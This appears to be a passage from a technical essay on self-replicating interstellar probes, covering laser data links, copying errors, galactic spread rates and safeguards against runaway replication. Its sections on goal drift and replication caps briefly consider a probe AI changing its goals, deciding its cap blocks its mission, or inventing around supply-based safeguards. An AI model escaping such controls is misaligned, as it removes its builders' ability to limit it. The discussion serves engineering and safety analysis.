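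Each photon can carry more than one bit. In pulse position modulation, the sender divides time into slots and sends a pulse in one of them. With 1,024 slots, the pulse's position conveys ten bits (2¹⁰ = 1,024), even if only one photon arrives. Laboratory experiments have reached 14.5 bits per photon. Stray light greatly reduces this in practice. Eubanks and colleagues assume about a quarter of a bit per photon for their swarm, but still expect it to return 0.9 kilobits a second, or 3.38 gigabytes a year, similar to what the New Horizons spacecraft sent back from Pluto.

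*A Starshot Communication Downlink* (Parkin, 2020) calculates data rates of 260 bits to 1.5 kilobits per second for a 100-watt laser and a 30-metre telescope. That laser would need at least 100,000 times the gram-scale craft's one milliwatt of power. Light from Alpha Centauri A would drown out much of the signal at first. For a flyby, this interference would fade over about four months as the star and the probe move apart in the sky.

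A replicating probe stays near its star, so any receiver listening to it must always block the starlight. Seen from Earth, a transmitter orbiting Proxima close enough to power its solar cells would be at most 0.03 arcseconds from the star, about the finest detail a 10-metre telescope can resolve. It would be better to put the transmitter much further out and send it power from closer to the star.

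The delay also means that the receiver must wait years for a lost passage to be resent, so the sender has to build in enough redundancy to survive bad weather and equipment failures. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) points to delay-tolerant networking, methods developed for an "interplanetary internet" that avoid the constant acknowledgements ordinary networks rely on. Even a simple flyby requires some messages from Earth. *Interstellar Mission Communications Low Background Regime* (Lubin, Messerschmitt and Morrison, 2018) proposes sending each probe a short message to adjust its laser's wavelength, because small differences in speed change the wavelength received at Earth.

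### Sending an AI to the probe

A probe travelling at 0.01c takes 425 years to reach Proxima, so its AI is at least that old when it arrives. A newer AI sent by laser could get there in little more than four years. Hein and Baxter describe such a "traveling AI", which could explore one star system and then return home or move to another probe as a signal travelling at the speed of light. *The Search for Technosignatures* relays a similar suggestion that civilisations might send each other a whole language model instead of a short greeting, so that the receivers could question it while waiting for the next transmission.

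The table shows how long various links would take to send one terabyte, the size of the model in the server example. The rates in rows three to five assume one bit per photon and no losses.

| Link between Earth and Proxima | Data rate | Time for one terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| Parkin's 100-watt laser to Earth | 0.26 to 1.5 kb/s | 170 to 980 years |
| Swarm of Eubanks and colleagues to Earth | 0.9 kb/s | about 280 years |
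| 10 watts, 4-metre transmitter, to a hundred 10-metre telescopes | 3.1 kb/s | about 80 years |
| 1 megawatt, 10-metre transmitter on Earth, to a 1-metre receiver | 190 kb/s | 16 months |
| The same, to a 10-metre receiver | 19 Mb/s | 5 days |
| 20 watts, 30-metre transmitter, to receivers equal to a 10-km telescope | 390 Mb/s | 6 hours |

Sending an AI to a probe is easier than sending one back to Earth, because Earth can supply far more power than the probe can. With a one-metre telescope, the first probe to reach a star could receive an update within a couple of years. Once it had built a 10-metre telescope, it could receive a new model every week. If the senders had a kilometre-wide laser array for launching sails, they could use a megawatt from it to send a terabyte to the one-metre telescope in just over an hour.

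The probe's computer limits what the senders can usefully transmit. A model too big for its memory will not run, and the memory should also have room for the old software in case the new version fails. New software can improve a factory's planning and provide better designs, but it cannot replace a broken robot arm.

For more distant stars, settled systems could relay signals. Received power falls with the square of the distance, so a signal sent 100 light-years in ten equal hops reaches each relay with a hundred times the power it would have after a single hop. *Engineering an Interstellar Communications Network by Deploying Relay Probes* (2022) notes that a probe could also analyse and condense its data before sending it, which makes better use of a slow link.

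*Interstellar communication network. III. Locating deep space nodes* (2021) proposes using the Sun as a lens. The Sun's gravity bends passing light to a focus that begins at about 550 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. The senders would launch a second probe in the opposite direction from the first to collect the concentrated signal there. Even that receiver would need considerable intelligence, because at 1,000 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, exchanging messages with home would take over eleven days.

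An AI can travel as a signal only to places that already have a machine to receive and run it. The first machine at each new star must therefore arrive as a probe and set up its factory using the AI it brought or an update it receives there.

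## Copying errors and control over later generations

A probe passes three things to its descendants: stored data containing the designs and software, machines built by its own machines, and an AI with goals. Over the generations, the data can pick up bit errors, parts can gradually drift out of tolerance, and even a perfectly copied AI can change its goals as it learns. A safeguard against one of these problems may not prevent the others.

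### Kowald's error catastrophe

In *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, Kowald (2016) argues that accumulated copying errors could explain why nobody has found alien probes in the solar system. Many civilisations may have launched them, but each line of probes deteriorates and dies out before it gets far.

The idea comes from research on ageing in cells. Ribosomes, which build a cell's proteins, themselves contain proteins, so faulty ribosomes might build even worse ones. In mathematical models from the 1970s, if accuracy is below a critical level, errors multiply until protein production collapses, which biologists call an error catastrophe. Above that level, the error rate stabilises, as it normally does in living cells.

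Kowald illustrates the first outcome with a simple model of probes. Each generation works 95% as well as the one before, so after n generations a probe's function is

S = 0.95ⁿ

Building the next probe takes 425/(S − 0.1) years, where S is the fraction of function remaining. The time is 500 years for the first copy and grows without limit as function falls towards 10%. With stars five light-years apart and probes travelling at 0.01c, the first 100 light-years take 29,000 years and the next 100 take 114,000. Replication stops at the 45th generation, about 225 light-years from home.

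This result depends heavily on the assumed loss. At 1% per generation, the limit would be about 1,150 light-years, and at 0.01% it would be over 100,000 light-years, roughly the width of the galaxy. The result also depends on the assumption that losses always accumulate, which rules out the steady state that cells reach. Whether losses would accumulate in a real probe has to be considered separately for its data, hardware and goals.

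### Stored data

The chemist Manfred Eigen showed in 1971 that copying errors set a limit on how much information a replicator can maintain, a result that *The Error Correction Recursion Problem* (2026) applies to machines. If a description has L symbols and each has a probability μ of coming out wrong, the chance of a perfect copy is

(1 − μ)^L ≈ e^(−μL)

The lineage persists only if the chance that a copy has no harmful errors, multiplied by the reproductive advantage of error-free probes over faulty ones, exceeds one. If faulty copies cannot replicate, that advantage is the number of copies each working probe makes. For a probe that makes two copies, harmful errors must therefore average less than about 0.7 per copy.

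Suppose a probe's description takes up 10¹⁴ bits, or 12.5 terabytes. Ellery and Eiben, in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, say that space systems routinely achieve an error rate of one bit in a billion. At that rate, each copy would contain 100,000 errors. Even if only one in a thousand were harmful, the lineage would be far beyond Eigen's limit.

Keeping several copies of the data solves most of this problem. With three copies, the probe compares them bit by bit and takes the majority value, so a wrong bit survives only if at least two copies are wrong in the same place, which has a probability of about 3μ². With five copies, at least three must be wrong, and the probability is about 10μ³. The table assumes that every new probe receives a complete, corrected set.

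| Copies compared | Chance that a bit is wrong | Errors in one line after 10,000 generations | Errors in making 100 billion probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁹ | 1 billion | 10¹⁶ |
| 3 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 3 | 30 million |
| 5 | 10⁻²⁶ | 10⁻⁸ | 0.1 |

Error-correcting codes protect data with less memory than keeping three copies. One code that Ellery and Eiben describe adds 32 bytes to every 223 bytes of data and can repair up to 16 wrong bytes anywhere in the block. It needs about 14% extra memory, compared with 200% for three copies.

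A parent can also withhold a faulty copy. Building on Tipler's suggestion, Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, proposes a checksum, a short number calculated from the whole description. A 256-bit checksum would miss a random change about once in 10⁷⁷ times. The parent should do the checking, because a damaged copy might have a damaged checking routine.

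The table's figures hold only if errors in different copies are independent. A fault in the copying unit could write the same wrong bit into all five copies. If this happened once in a million generations, the chance of it happening within 10,000 generations would be 1%, a million times the table's figure for five copies. The probe also has to compare its copies often. If it didn't compare them during a crossing and radiation made one bit in a million wrong, voting among five copies would leave about ten errors after 10,000 generations.

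Ellery (2022), in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, recommends magnetic core memory, which stores bits in small magnetised rings threaded with wire. It resists radiation, and a factory could make it from much the same materials as an electric motor. But by Ellery's figures, even the densest version holds only 2.5 million bits per cubic metre, so one copy of the 10¹⁴-bit description would fill a cube 340 metres on a side. A probe that used this memory would need a far shorter description.

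With denser memory and well-separated copies, digital data could probably last for as many generations as a probe needs. Kowald does not dispute this, because in his model the hardware declines "without a single bit being changed".

### Worn tools and false measurements

A bit has only two valid values, so copying can restore a weak 1 to full strength. But a shaft that is three micrometres too wide stays that way unless something measures it, and the parent's factory made the gauge. If that gauge reads one micrometre short, every part it approves will be wrong by that amount, including the parts of the next gauge.

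A simple formula shows when such errors build up. Let e be the error in the parent's tools, a the share of it that passes to the next generation's tools, and b the new error that each generation adds:

next error = a × e + b

If a is less than one, the error settles at b/(1 − a). With a at one half and b at one micrometre, it never exceeds two micrometres. If a is one, one-micrometre errors add up to a centimetre after 10,000 generations if they all point the same way, or typically to a tenth of a millimetre if their directions are random. If a is greater than one, the error grows exponentially. The ribosome models have the same two outcomes, an error that settles or one that grows exponentially, and a equal to one is the borderline case between them.

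To keep *a* below one, the factory needs standards that it does not inherit. Light from a given kind of atom has the same wavelength at every star, so it can serve as a ruler. The factory can calibrate thermometers against the melting points of pure metals. Machinists can make a flat surface without a flat reference by grinding three plates against one another in pairs. The stored description only has to explain how to use these methods.

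In the 2025 paper on technosignatures, Ellery replies to Kowald that error-correcting codes and limits on generations would prevent an error catastrophe. These measures protect the data but do not answer Kowald's argument about hardware. Ellery also replies that precise measurement and calibration could maintain manufacturing quality. This does address the hardware argument and seems right in principle, but the paper supports it only by citing a popular history of precision engineering.

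Calibration can correct only errors in properties that the factory measures. A bearing with a trace impurity might have the right size and strength, pass inspection, and still crack after 300 years. If the impurity came from the furnace that makes the next furnace, the defect could persist in later generations. Testing samples until they fail would reveal it, but for slow defects the test might take as long as the crossing. No machine shop has yet reproduced itself, so nobody has measured *a* for a real factory.

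Freitas and Merkle expect any replicator to wear out or suffer damage after a finite number of copies. That alone would not end a lineage, as long as each probe made enough good copies first.

### Whether builders would accept decline

Kowald concedes that engineers could build probes that avoid an error catastrophe, but thinks they would have no reason to. Even without errors, his probes would take 40,000 years to reach a star 200 light-years away. He guesses that intelligent beings live for a few thousand years at most, so they would care little about results so far in the future and would prefer probes that replicate quickly.

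Replication is slow when manufacturing is very inaccurate, because the factory runs badly, and also when it is very accurate, because the factory needs more inspection and rejects more parts. Replication is fastest somewhere between these extremes, and Kowald places that point below the accuracy needed to avoid a catastrophe. He gives only a sketched curve, with no calculation, and the fastest point could equally well lie above that accuracy.

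Kowald's explanation also has to cover every civilisation that launches probes, including any that plans for the very long term. His model applies the same 5% loss to every line of probes. In practice some lines would lose less than others, and those lines would spread furthest because better probes copy themselves faster. Hardware drift is a serious engineering problem, but Kowald has not shown that it would stop all probes.

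### Goals that change

Kowald assumes that probes "will never change their minds or question their mission". That is reasonable for a machine running a fixed program, but a probe that redesigns parts and diagnoses new faults probably has to learn, and learning changes the AI. After a thousand years at one star, the AI it copies into its offspring may differ a good deal from the one that arrived. A checksum would detect that the AI had changed, but not whether it had learned something useful or acquired a new goal.

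The builders might therefore try to lock the goals. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AI with general human-level abilities would make it possible to preserve detailed goals perfectly, and to build institutions that pursue them for millions and plausibly trillions of years. The arithmetic of error correction strongly supports the claim about preservation, but it gives less support to the claim about pursuit, because an AI still has to interpret its instructions in situations the builders never imagined. The effect of an instruction to leave living things alone, for example, would change if the AI's idea of what counts as alive changed.

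Goals stored in a separate file would be fairly easy to lock. In current AI models, however, whatever acts as a goal is spread through the same parameters as the knowledge, so training that changes one can change the other. To avoid this, every new probe could start with the original AI and receive what its ancestors learned as written records. Drift would then build up over only one generation, though identical AIs that read different records could still reach different conclusions.

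Ellery and Eiben would go further and forbid learning altogether. Their replicators, designed for the Moon, would have neural networks with fixed connections. They could receive messages but not send them to one another, to prevent them from pooling their computing power. Ellery and Eiben admit that forbidding learning is difficult because their analogue circuits would vary slightly in manufacture and need fine adjustment, which is itself a kind of learning.

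The drawback is greater for an interstellar probe, which would struggle in unfamiliar surroundings like the Explorer that Hein and Baxter describe. Locking would also preserve any mistake in the original goals. The best compromise is probably to lock the goals and let the skills change, but this works only if engineers can separate the two.

Wiley thinks that a sufficiently intelligent probe would notice if its offspring were dangerously abnormal. He argues that if a group of brilliant and wise humans would not turn into a galactic cancer, we should not expect equally intelligent machines to do so. The comparison is less reassuring about whether probes would keep their original goals, since human groups often change their aims within a few generations and colonies have frequently broken with the countries that founded them.

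### Limits on runaway replication

A probe that kept copying itself without restraint could consume whatever it reached. Carl Sagan and William Newman argued in 1983 that this danger would stop prudent civilisations from ever building self-replicating probes. Wiley considers the risk small and compares it to cancer, in which cells divide uncontrollably. He estimates that a human body goes through 10¹⁶ cell divisions in a lifetime, about 100,000 times the number of copies needed to send a probe to every star in the galaxy, yet many people never get cancer.

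Nicholson and Forgan (2013), in *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales*, object that a probe is much more complicated than a cell, with many cell-like components and complex software. A runaway probe could also move on to another star, whereas a cancer usually dies with its host. Nicholson and Forgan still agree with Wiley that the danger would not deter every civilisation.

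Ellery proposes a cap on generations, modelled on telomeres, the caps on chromosomes that shorten as cells divide. Each probe's memory would have a tail of blank cells, and the probe would physically remove one before making a copy. The offspring would inherit the shortened tail, and once no cells remained, replication would stop. If every machine makes two copies per generation and all of them keep working, the population triples each time:

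population = 3^(number of generations)

Thirteen generations give about 1.6 million machines, and 24 give about 280 billion. (Ellery's figure of 424 billion adds together the populations after each generation, which counts the older machines repeatedly.)

For interstellar probes, this cap of 24 generations restricts distance much more tightly than the number of probes. With hops of five light-years, the probes would reach only 120 light-years, a region with roughly 29,000 stars. Crossing the galaxy in such hops would take around 20,000 generations. A counter set that high would put no practical limit on the population, so the builders would also need to limit the number of probes at each star.

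Ellery warns that the second counter, which has to stop each machine after two copies per generation, could jam and let the machine replicate without control, much like a cancer cell. As a last defence, Ellery would store a computer virus that activates when a machine starts a third copy. The virus would retrain the machine's neural networks to output only their own settings. In an interview for Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe*, Ellery doubted that runaway replication was realistic but thought engineers should address the fear of it.

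Selection would strongly favour any copy that lost its cap. Once the capped probes had stopped replicating, every probe still replicating would descend from one that had lost its cap. To keep the chance of even one such loss below 1% among 1.6 million copies, each copy must have less than one chance in 160 million of losing the cap in a way that its offspring inherit.

Selection cannot act, however, until such a copy exists. With five-way voting and independent errors, the chance that a new probe's data contains any wrong bit is about one in a trillion, and very few such errors would disable the cap while leaving the replicator intact. Ellery and Eiben suggest also designing the description so that any mutation makes the machine sterile. Probes seem more likely to lose the cap through a mechanical fault in the counter, or because an AI decides the cap is preventing it from achieving its goals.

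Replicators would find it harder to get around a missing material than a counter. For replicators on the Moon, Ellery and Eiben propose controlling the supply of sodium and chlorine from Earth, and of certain metals from a central lunar depot. Nobody could run such a depot for probes at other stars, but the builders could send a fixed stock of one essential part and leave out its design. The probes' dependence on "vitamins", the parts they cannot make themselves, would then serve as a safeguard. No random error would give them a way to make the part, although a capable AI might eventually invent one.

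### Predators and prey

In 2005 Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand suggested that some mutated probes might begin to eat others, and so keep the total number low. Another probe would be a good source of material because it already contains the right metals in refined form.

Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, tested the idea with equations that biologists use for animals such as foxes and rabbits. He simulated 500 stars between about 23,000 and 33,000 light-years from the galaxy's centre, linked in a network along which both kinds of probe could travel. Leaving out travel, the numbers of prey R and predators P at each star follow

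dR/dt = bR(1 − R/K) − dRP

dP/dt = gRP − mP

Prey multiply at rate b until they approach K, the most the system can support. Predators catch them at a rate set by d, turn them into new predators at a rate set by g, and die at rate m. In the basic case, K is 20,000 prey per star. The populations balance at about 1,000 prey and 430 predators, so predation keeps prey 95% below K but still leaves many in every system.

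Across the network, the predator and prey populations rose and fell with a period of about nine million years before settling. When Forgan made travel between stars a million times rarer, the populations took 200 to 400 million years to settle but reached similar totals. When growth rates differed from star to star, the oscillations continued. Large numbers of prey survived in every case, and Forgan concludes that predators cannot explain the absence of visible probes.

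That conclusion is stronger than the simulations justify. The ratio m/g determines the number of surviving prey, and Forgan chose both rates without any data on probes. If predators died 10,000 times more slowly for the same g, the equations would leave an average of 0.1 prey per star, so most systems would have none. In the model, the stars also stay in fixed positions and raw materials never run out.

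Wiley had already given a different reason to doubt the idea. Probes at the edge of an expanding region move outward as fast as they can, so predators that appear behind them and travel at the same speed never catch up. Nicholson and Forgan accept this but point out that probes that stay at explored stars would still be vulnerable.

Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, identify a more basic problem with Forgan's model, in which predators starve without prey. A mutated probe could presumably still mine asteroids, so they added mining as a second food supply, along with a small, steady rate at which prey mutate into predators. As long as mining alone lets predators multiply faster than they die, they drive the original probes to extinction and then spread almost as fast as the originals would have, so predation hardly reduces the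 number of probes in the galaxy.

Their model leaves out distance and, like Forgan's, uses invented rates. The result does not depend on the exact rates, but it does require the mutants to remain good miners. Chen and colleagues therefore advise against a "kill" code that stops a probe from gathering resources when it no longer recognises the original design as its own kind. Linking recognition to resource gathering makes a single mutation more likely to damage both and produce a predator that can live only on other probes. Such predators could hold the population down. This advice is for builders who want probes to spread as widely as possible, and those more afraid of losing control might reasonably include the code anyway.

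## How fast copies would spread through the galaxy

If each copy heads for a nearby star that no other probe has reached, the probes spread outwards as a front, with factories behind it and untouched stars ahead. Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues (2019), in *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect*, work out the front's speed from the length of one generation. A probe flies a distance d at speed v, then needs a replication time T before its copies leave, so the front advances by d every d/v + T years:

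front speed = d / (d/v + T)

The table is based on an assumed hop length of 10 light-years and replication time of 500 years. The galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across, so a crossing takes 10,000 hops. Universe Today's *Beyond "Fermi's Paradox" XV* gives the galaxy's age as 13.5 billion years.

| Probe speed | Flight time per hop | Time per generation | Time to cross the galaxy | Share of the galaxy's age |
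|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1c | 100 years | 600 years | 6 million years | 0.04% |
| 0.01c | 1,000 years | 1,500 years | 15 million years | 0.1% |
| 30 km/s | 100,000 years | 100,500 years | 1 billion years | 7% |

At 0.1c, probes spend five-sixths of each generation building copies, so flying ten times slower makes the galactic crossing only two and a half times longer. Even infinitely fast probes would need 5 million years. Even if replication took 50,000 years, probes flying at 0.01c would cross the galaxy in about 510 million years.

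Low speed therefore delays the spread but does not prevent it, as long as the probes survive their flights. In the last row, each probe must still work after 100,000 years in space.

The formula also assumes that the hops lie in a straight line. Cartin (2011), in *On the maximum sufficient range of interstellar vessels*, measured the detours on a map of real stars near the Sun. The route to a star averages 1.3 times the straight-line distance for ships that can fly up to 9.5 light-years between stops, and 2.9 times for ships limited to 7.5 light-years. The times in the table could therefore be too short by a factor of up to about three, but even tripled they are well below the galaxy's age.

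Older estimates fall in the same range. Universe Today reports that Michael Hart estimated in 1975 that crossing the galaxy would take 650,000 years without stops and 2 million with short ones. Tipler estimated 300 million years for self-replicating machines on rockets like those of 1980. Crossing 100,000 light-years in that time requires an average speed of 100 km/s, about six times Voyager 1's speed, so his estimate was somewhat optimistic for such rockets. Centauri Dreams cites a calculation by the astronomer Jason Wright that probes at Voyager-like speeds would reach every star within 2 billion years. The formula gives 1.8 billion years at Voyager's 17 km/s.

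### The reproduction number

A crossing time means little if the line of probes dies out on the way. Whether it does depends on the reproduction number, the average number of a probe's copies that themselves succeed in replicating:

reproduction number = copies launched × chance of arrival × chance of successful replication

Suppose each probe launches three copies and 70% of them arrive. If half of the arrivals replicate, the reproduction number is 3 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 1.05. If only 45% do, it is 0.945. The table starts with 1,000 working probes and shows the average number that replicate in later generations, assuming plenty of stars remain unvisited.

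| Generation | Reproduction number 1.05 | Reproduction number 0.945 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 50 | 11,500 | 59 |
| 100 | 130,000 | 3 or 4 |
| 200 | 17 million | 0.01 |

A difference of five percentage points in one step determines whether the probes fill the galaxy or disappear. In the declining case, each original probe's line averages 18 replicating probes, including the original, so the expedition sets up about 18,000 factories in a galaxy of 100 billion stars.

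Faster flight helps the declining line of probes only if it raises one of the three factors, for example by leaving less time for parts to age. With the hops in the earlier table, the line is down to its last few probes after 60,000 years at 0.1c, or 150,000 years at 0.01c. In both cases it has got no further than about 1,000 light-years from home.

Even if each probe produces slightly more than one working copy on average, a small population can die out through bad luck. If each probe makes three copies, and each copy independently has a 35% chance of success, a line that starts from one working probe has an 86% chance of eventually dying out. Starting with 30 working probes reduces the chance that all the lines die out to about 1%.

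Builders can often correct a low reproduction number by launching more copies. For example, adding a fourth copy raises the number from 0.945 to 1.26. The more serious threats to a front are therefore problems that extra copies cannot solve, such as a gap too wide to cross or a fault that every copy shares.

### Slingshots past the stars

Nicholson and Forgan simulated self-replicating probes one star at a time, in a box of up to 200,000 stars. The probes' engines could propel them at up to 9 km/s. In one version the probes stopped at each star and started again, and in another they swung past without braking.

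A slingshot around a star can add speed to a probe, much as a ball gains speed by bouncing off an oncoming train. The star's gravity turns the probe without changing its speed relative to the star. But the star is moving through the galaxy, so a probe that leaves in the right direction takes some of that motion with it. Over many passes, the simulated probes reached around 0.01c.

Replication shortened the exploration of the box more than slingshots did. It cut the time from about 10 billion years to between 5 and 10 million for probes that stopped, and from 100 million to about 1 million for probes that used slingshots. Nicholson and Forgan then extrapolated to the whole galaxy and got roughly 100 million years with stops and 10 million with slingshots.

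The 100-million-year figure cannot be right for a galaxy 100,000 light-years across, because a straight flight over that distance at 9 km/s takes 3.3 billion years. Ten million years is barely possible with slingshots, and only if the probes travel at 0.01c almost from the start. The simulated stars were also about 12 times as densely packed as those near the Sun.

Another problem is that the simulated probes build copies in flight from gas and dust they collect on the way, which adds no time to the trip. Most of that material is hydrogen and helium. To collect a tonne of dust over a 10-light-year flight through gas with one atom per cubic centimetre, a probe would need a scoop about 28 km wide. A probe that stopped to mine an asteroid instead would lose the speed it had gained from slingshots, so slingshots seem better suited to flyby scouts than to replicators.

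These simulations model only machines, and the probes leave no permanent gaps. In the slingshot runs, however, visiting the last 1% of the stars nearly tripled the total time, because every probe had instant information about which stars others had claimed and avoided them even when it was much closer than the probe that had claimed them. Better rules for assigning targets would probably remove most of this delay, though real probes would also have to work with information that is years old.

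### Percolation

Landis (1998), in *The Fermi Paradox*, proposed a model in which a colonization front can leave gaps. Ships have a maximum range, and each colony soon develops its own culture. With probability P, that culture sends out colonies, and otherwise it never does.

Mathematicians call this kind of spread a percolation problem, after the way water seeps through porous rock with some pores blocked. Let P be the probability that a colony founds further colonies. If P is below a critical value, colonies that don't expand eventually surround those that do, and the spread stops. If P is above it, the spread can continue indefinitely but leaves pockets of unsettled stars. Near the critical value, both settled and unsettled regions can be of any size.

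Landis's example uses a P of one third on a grid where each star has six neighbours. *Quantifying the Fermi paradox in the local Solar neighborhood* (Cartin, 2014) gives the critical value for that grid as about 0.312. The example is therefore very close to the point where large gaps are most likely, and a P of 0.6 or 0.7 would leave far fewer large gaps.

The grid also shows that a reproduction number of one is not quite enough once probes compete for stars. At the critical value, a colony has on average 1.6 potential expanders among its five neighbours other than the star its founders came from. It needs more than one because colonies with different parents often aim for the same star. A builder who ignores these overlaps when calculating the reproduction number should aim for well above one.

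Landis attributes the gaps to settlers who lose interest in settling, which a probe with fixed goals would not do. However, a star where the probe cannot replicate stops the spread just as effectively, so for machines P becomes the share of stars where replication succeeds.

Wiley objects that the blockages need not last. He reran the model with a P of one third and let each colony die after 20 time steps, which freed its star for new settlers. In another run, colonies had a 1% chance per step of changing their minds about expanding. Either change let the spread get past the blockages and reach the whole grid, although the entire civilisation would have died out if colonies had died too quickly.

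When a probe fails, a neighbouring system can send another, but whether that fills the gap in the machine front depends on why the first one failed. If a rock fell on the factory, the second probe will probably succeed. If the target system has no ore that the design can use, all later attempts will fail too, and the gap will stay until somebody changes the design.

In other models, the front is slow rather than patchy. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues describe calculations from 1981 in which William Newman and Carl Sagan assumed that only well-populated worlds send out ships. If populations grow slowly, filling the galaxy could then take longer than its present age. That delay depends on the settlers being biological, since a probe can launch its copies as soon as they are ready, without waiting for its star system to become crowded.

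### Moving stars

The stars in these percolation models stay where they are. *Upper limits on the probability of an interstellar civilization arising* (2015), which applies Landis's approach to real star positions, calls the neglect of their motion an important caveat. Stars near the Sun move relative to one another at around 30 km/s, so one that is out of range now may come within range later. If there are n suitable stars per unit volume, moving at a typical speed u, the average wait for one to come within a distance d is

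wait = 1 / (πnd²u)

Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues put the density of stars at 0.0023 per cubic light-year. If all of them are suitable targets, a probe with a range of one light-year waits about 1.4 million years for one to come within reach, and a probe with a range of a tenth of a light-year waits about 140 million years.

The fastest stars move at about 100 km/s and would carry settlements with them. From this, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues estimate that a front would need at most 300 million years to cross the galaxy, however slow its probes or short their range. This is less than a third of the time in the last row of the first table. The figure is rough because stars orbit the galaxy's centre rather than crossing it in straight lines. The team also expects the galaxy's rotation to mix the stars further and speed up the spread.

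Settling the stars behind the front would not take much longer. Going from one settled system to 100 billion takes about 37 doublings, so the galaxy is old enough for this unless each doubling takes more than about 270 million years.

All this applies to machines as well as to living settlers, but stellar motion makes up for a probe's short range only if its factory is extremely durable. A factory waiting for a star to drift past has to repair itself and stay in working order for perhaps a million years.

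### Settlements that die

A front can also pass through the whole galaxy and leave much of it empty later. Suppose a settlement lasts for a time Tₛ and can found a new one every Tₗ years. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues find that births and deaths balance when

settled share = 1 − Tₗ/Tₛ

The ratio Tₛ/Tₗ is the number of new settlements each settlement could found in its lifetime if all its targets were free. This is the reproduction number, so the share of suitable systems occupied at any time is one minus its inverse. That share is 90% for a reproduction number of 10, 50% for 2, and about 5% for 1.05.

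Their simulations, with 10,000 moving stars, a range of 10 light-years and a speed of 0.01c, produced patchier settlement than the formula. In one run, settlements lasted 125,000 years but founded a new one only every 210,000 years on average, so they should all have died out. Some survived in clusters of suitable stars that happened to lie close together, because neighbours resettled each system after its settlement failed. In a run where a few such clusters persisted, a given system had about an 89% chance of going a million years without settlers.

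Factories wear out, so machines could produce the same pattern. But Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues also count a settlement as dead if its culture permanently gives up settling, which is less likely for machines with fixed goals. And a system would count as empty once its factory stopped, even though the mines and wreckage would remain, perhaps for a very long time on a moon without air or weather.

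### Scarce targets and limited range

Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues allow for the possibility that settlers can use only a fraction of star systems. They call this the Aurora effect, after a Kim Stanley Robinson novel about a seemingly habitable world that people cannot settle. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping 2026), which is mainly about spread between galaxies, argues that the effect is probably weaker for machines.

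Self-replicating probes don't seem to need air or water, but they do need fuel and raw materials. Freitas's probe has to find a gas giant for its fuel and a suitable moon for its factory. Ellery expects probes to go where stars are rich enough in elements heavier than helium. A probe that relied on one scarce ore might find fewer usable systems than living settlers would.

Scarcity matters because it widens the gaps that a probe has to cross. In simulations with fixed stars, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues found that nearly all the suitable stars could be reached from one another once

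number of suitable stars per cubic light-year × range³ ≥ 0.88

The table applies this rule to the density of stars near the Sun.

| Share of stars that suit the probe | Range needed | Flight time at 0.01c |
|---|---|---|
| All | 7 light-years | 700 years |
| 1 in 10 | 16 light-years | 1,600 years |
| 1 in 100 | 34 light-years | 3,400 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 73 light-years | 7,300 years |

The range a probe needs rises only as the cube root of the scarcity of usable stars. A probe that can use one star in ten needs just over twice the range of one that can use every star, so a moderate shortage of targets is fairly easy to overcome.

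As ships' range increases, isolated groups of stars abruptly join into a connected network. Cartin's 2011 study covers 689 systems within 49 light-years, including dim ones such as brown dwarfs. Ships with a range of 7.2 light-years could travel among only five of these systems, including the Sun's, but with a range of 7.8 light-years they could reach 399. The first row of the table, which is based on randomly placed stars, agrees well with this result.

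In the 2014 study, Cartin used a larger region, about 130 light-years in radius, and also tried leaving out multiple stars and the dimmest single ones. With those stars excluded, ships with a range of 13.7 light-years could connect the Sun to only seven other stars, although a separate group of 922 existed in the same region. Adding a third of a light-year to the range joined the Sun to a network of about a thousand. A civilisation could therefore settle hundreds of nearby stars and still be unable to reach Earth. This gap appears because the settlers skip some stars, and machines that could also use the dim ones would have much shorter hops.

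Range limits apply to machines as well as living travelers. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues note that Ashworth's 2014 classification of possible explanations for why nobody has visited Earth includes maximum range and speed. Some published limits depend on how long the senders are willing to wait. *Project Icarus* (2011), for example, sets a realistic maximum of about 15 light-years for a fusion craft that must arrive within a century. A replicating probe has no such deadline, so its range is its speed multiplied by the time it keeps working.

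Low speed can stop a front of probes from spreading by shortening each probe's range. A probe that lasts 1,000 years can fly 10 light-years at 0.01c, which is enough to keep the front moving if more than about 40% of stars are suitable. At 30 km/s, the same probe travels only a tenth of a light-year and would have to wait for stars to pass nearby.

How much extra copies extend the range depends on what destroys the probes. Cartin suggests treating failure as equally likely in every light-year, which is reasonable for collisions with dust. If such probes travel 10 light-years on average before failing, about 5% of them survive a flight of 30 light-years. Launching 60 from one system would give a 95% chance that at least one arrives. Extra copies help much less against ageing, because identical probes tend to wear out at about the same time.

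A single generation with enough industry could also launch directly at many distant stars, and so avoid depending on a chain of short hops.

### Failures that recur at every star

Suppose engineers give a new probe a 60% chance of replicating. This might mean that six stars in ten have the right materials, in which case ten probes that reach different stars have only about one chance in 10,000 of all failing. It might instead mean that the engineers are 60% sure the design works at all. Then there is a 40% chance that all ten will fail, and sending a thousand would not improve the odds.

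Many of the problems in building a copy could be of this second kind. The probe might be unable to make a furnace lining from any common rock, or its AI might misread the same warning sign wherever it goes. The reproduction number would then be zero at every star, even if the engineers' average estimate before launch was well above one.

One successful copy at another star would rule out many such faults, and successes at several kinds of star would rule out more, but neither would rule out a fault that builds up over generations, like the drift in Kowald's model. If the reproduction number starts at 2 and falls by 1% each generation, it drops below one after 69 generations. With hops of 10 light-years, the front has travelled at most about 700 light-years by then, and the number of probes at the front begins to fall. A fixed stock of vitamins would end the spread more suddenly.

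If each probe launched twice as many copies, the starting number of successful copies per probe would double to 4, and the population would keep growing for 138 generations, or about 1,400 light-years. To cross the galaxy, the probes would have to stop that number from falling over the generations.

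## Launching probes from a fully industrialised star system

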